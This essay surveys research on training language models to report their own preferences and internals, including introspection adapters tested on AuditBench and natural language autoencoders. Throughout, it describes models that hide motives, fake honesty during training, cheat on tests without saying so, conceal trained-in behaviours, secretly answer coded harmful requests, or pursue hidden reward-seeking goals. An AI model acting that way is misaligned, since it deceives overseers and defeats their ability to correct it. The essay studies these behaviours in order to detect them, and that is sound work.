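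Researchers can test self-reports in many more domains, but only where they can check the answers. Trusting reports beyond those domains will always be an extrapolation. It could fail because a model may have an incentive to hide a motive that its developers would remove, whereas it has no incentive to hide a dislike of high ceilings.

### The limits the authors acknowledge

Plunkett and colleagues concede that shopping decisions are not the ones that matter most for safety, and say they are working on more realistic cases. This limit matters mainly for people who hope to use self-reports to expose dangerous motives, since a model that can accurately describe how it chooses between condos may still misdescribe its goals.

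The bigger problem for debugging is that the training has been tested only on decisions that involve weighing attributes. If a model invents a court case in a legal brief, a list of attribute weights would not tell an engineer why the model produced the name or why it failed to notice that the case did not exist.

The most serious limit, which the authors acknowledge, is that their approach would not help with a model that already deceives its developers and understands its situation well enough to fake honesty during training. Such a model could report its condo weights accurately, because researchers can check those, and lie about whatever they cannot check. Its test scores would then look the same as an honest model's. The authors therefore offer the method as one part of a package of safety training that might make deception less likely to arise. On this view, the training has to come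 before a model becomes deceptive, and good scores afterward cannot show that it worked.

### Making written reasoning more faithful

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers often leaves out factors that affected the answer. Developers could reward models for reasoning that looks honest, but many researchers consider this unsafe. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a test, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it, which makes the cheating harder to detect.

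Plunkett and colleagues suggest improving a model's written reasoning indirectly, by training the model to describe its internal processes accurately. They write that this could work "without introducing safety risks". They also suggest adapting their method to measure how faithful written reasoning is. One way would be to compare the weights that a model's reasoning implies with the weights that its choices reveal.

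The penalty for mentioning cheating applies whether or not the mention is true, whereas introspection training rewards reports for matching measured behaviour. If a loan model relies heavily on postcodes and the measurement is right, the model earns more reward by reporting that reliance than by concealing it.

However, the pressure to deceive can return. If the researchers' measurement is wrong, the training rewards the answer they expect over the true one. Developers will also want to act on what they learn. If they retrain a model each time it reports a bad motive, and treat the end of those reports as success, the model may keep the motive and stop reporting it. To avoid this, they would have to check the model's behaviour after retraining. The method seems to put less direct pressure on a model to hide things, which is a weaker claim than the researchers make. They have also not tested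 the benefit, and reporting five numbers is very different from writing pages of faithful reasoning.

### Plans for wider training

In their grant application on Manifund, Morris and Plunkett describe four ways to broaden the training. The simplest is to repeat the original method with other quantities, such as aversion to risk, losses or unequal outcomes. Another such quantity is time discounting, which is how much less a reward is worth if it comes later. For instance, researchers could use example choices to teach a model to value £100 in a year as highly as £60 today, and then train it to report that discount rate.

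The second idea is to measure a model's existing tendencies, rather than implanted preferences, in a much larger range of situations and train it to predict them. A third is to give the model problems with only a few possible strategies, such as mazes, where its behaviour shows which one it used, and train it to name that strategy. This comes closest to debugging, because the model would be reporting how it solved a particular problem.

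The last idea is to inject concepts into the model and train it to report them. The researchers would know which concepts they had injected, but untrained models do poorly at this task. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a large Qwen model named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". Training would have to teach such a model to identify the concept as well as to notice that something had changed. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such training can work, at least for the parts of the network it covers.

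Morris and Plunkett plan to compare these methods on their hidden-trigger test. They expected the grant to pay for six to eight months of computing, enough to run one or two versions of each experiment.

### Training models to explain their internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct answers taken from inside the network to find out whether a model explains its own internals better than another model can. They cite Plunkett and colleagues' work among earlier studies of whether models can describe themselves.

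Their main experiment used features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. They fed features from Llama 3.1 8B into a copy of the same model and fine-tuned the copy to describe in words what each one responded to. They also trained other models to describe the same features. To score a description, they used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text, then correlated the predictions with the actual responses.

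The researchers also tested the models on whole activation patterns, which had not appeared in training. Llama's descriptions scored .50, compared with .21 for Qwen3 8B. A Llama model with about nine times as many parameters scored .34, even with extra help in reading the smaller model's activations. Llama also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

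This advantage is not strictly self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, an earlier and very similar model, scored .49. Li and colleagues found that models whose activations resembled the target's tended to explain it better, so the benefit may come from familiarity with the format. The explainer was also a fine-tuned copy of the model it described, which stayed fixed. The explanations are no less useful to an overseer, who could use a closely related model as the explainer.

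In a second task, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations and asked what the model would then output. Qwen predicted its own output exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's in 54.1%. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers withheld the replacement activation, so that information added only 4.1 percentage points.

The third task is relevant to written reasoning. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, what the new answer would be. They chose questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases. Training raised its rate of fully correct predictions from 30.2% to 62.7%.

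A model can learn to acknowledge an influence that models usually leave out of their reasoning. However, the training and the test both used hints, and the model acknowledged them in a separate answer, so its ordinary reasoning may not have changed. The evidence for privileged access was also mixed. Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 33.1% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 18.2% of the time. On a similar task with hints, Binder and colleagues had found that models did not predict themselves better than other models did.

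### The case that self-explanation will scale

Belinda Li, the first author of that study, makes a broader case in an MIT CSAIL essay on introspective interpretability. The page is dated February 2024, but the essay's citation entry gives February 2026, which fits the later research it discusses. Li thanks Plunkett for comments on a draft.

Li argues that a model already uses its own internal representations to produce language, while an outside explainer first has to learn to translate them. Self-explanation should therefore need fewer examples. A model trained on several kinds of self-explanation might also combine them to answer questions it wasn't trained on. Part of this case is true by definition, because the essay calls a method introspective only if it beats an outside explainer with the same resources. It is not yet known how many useful tasks have such a method.

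The essay names several obstacles. One is that many explanations are too easy to teach a model introspection, because anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Another is that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it learned from may stop being true. Guo, Ruis and colleagues offer some reassurance in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and often found the explanations more faithful to the trained model's own current behaviour than to the behaviour in the training examples. This happened only when the two behaviours stayed similar enough throughout training.

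Li also considers it critical that training on one kind of explanation improves another. Plunkett and colleagues' second step has the same gap.

### Introspection adapters

The most direct test of that step is *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It aimed to get models to state what fine-tuning had taught them. It cites Plunkett and colleagues' work as earlier evidence of introspection but builds on a different method, Diff Interpretation Tuning.

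Researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its behaviour when asked. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

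One set of tests used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used the network's internals. Ten guesses still need a lot of checking, so this supports using self-reports as hypotheses more than trusting them unchecked.

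The adapter also did fairly well on models that secretly answered harmful requests written in code. A summary of its reports identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, although the reports never mentioned the code. Another model had learned 52 habits, all serving a hidden goal of getting high scores from the system that rated its answers. With the adapter it reported 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but it never reported the goal, which an overseer worried about power-seeking would most want to know.

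The researchers then trained a smaller model on varying numbers of behaviour categories. On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. More varied training helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, the kinds the safety argument depends on. Larger models might do better, since accuracy on the training categories rose steeply with model size.

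Behaviours that were already in the original model were harder to report than ones added later. In two test cases, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% and from 26% to 10%. The adapter also produced many false alarms, especially on the original model, where it often described behaviours from the adapter's training that the model did not have. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect in the strict sense.

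The design partly addresses the problem of faked honesty, because the suspect model takes no part in the adapter's training and so cannot game that training. But the AuditBench models hid their behaviour because researchers had trained them to deny it. A model that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals might respond differently.

### Reading activations without asking the model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain a model's activations without using self-reports. Their work grew out of methods for translating activations into text. They train two copies of a model together. One receives a single activation pattern and describes it in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. A closer match earns a higher reward, so the researchers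 do not need to know the right description.

The researchers give two reasons to prefer this to asking the model a follow-up question. When a model answers a question, it can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and these may differ from what it represented at the time. It may also lie. The describing copy is rewarded for capturing the activation, so they suggest it may be honest even when the original model would not be.

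The method has already helped with debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those evaluations the model had never voiced the suspicion.

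In another audit, investigators could use the descriptions to find a model's hidden goal without seeing its training data. The model had been trained to seek high scores from its scoring system. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had failed to reveal the same kind of goal, although the two studies used different models and procedures.

The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes instead. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the description is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a small model whose training began with implausible statements rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal version, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it produces about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it describes.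 An overseer might therefore ask the model first, which takes little computation, and use the descriptions to check the answers that matter most.

### Evidence about sentience

Plunkett and colleagues mention that accurate self-reports could also help researchers judge whether an AI system is sentient, which was Perez and Long's original aim. This use depends even more on accuracy carrying over from the reports a model is trained on, because researchers have no agreed way to check a model's report that it is in pain. It would also matter much more whether the model was introspecting, since it could repeat a stored sentence about pain whether or not it felt any.
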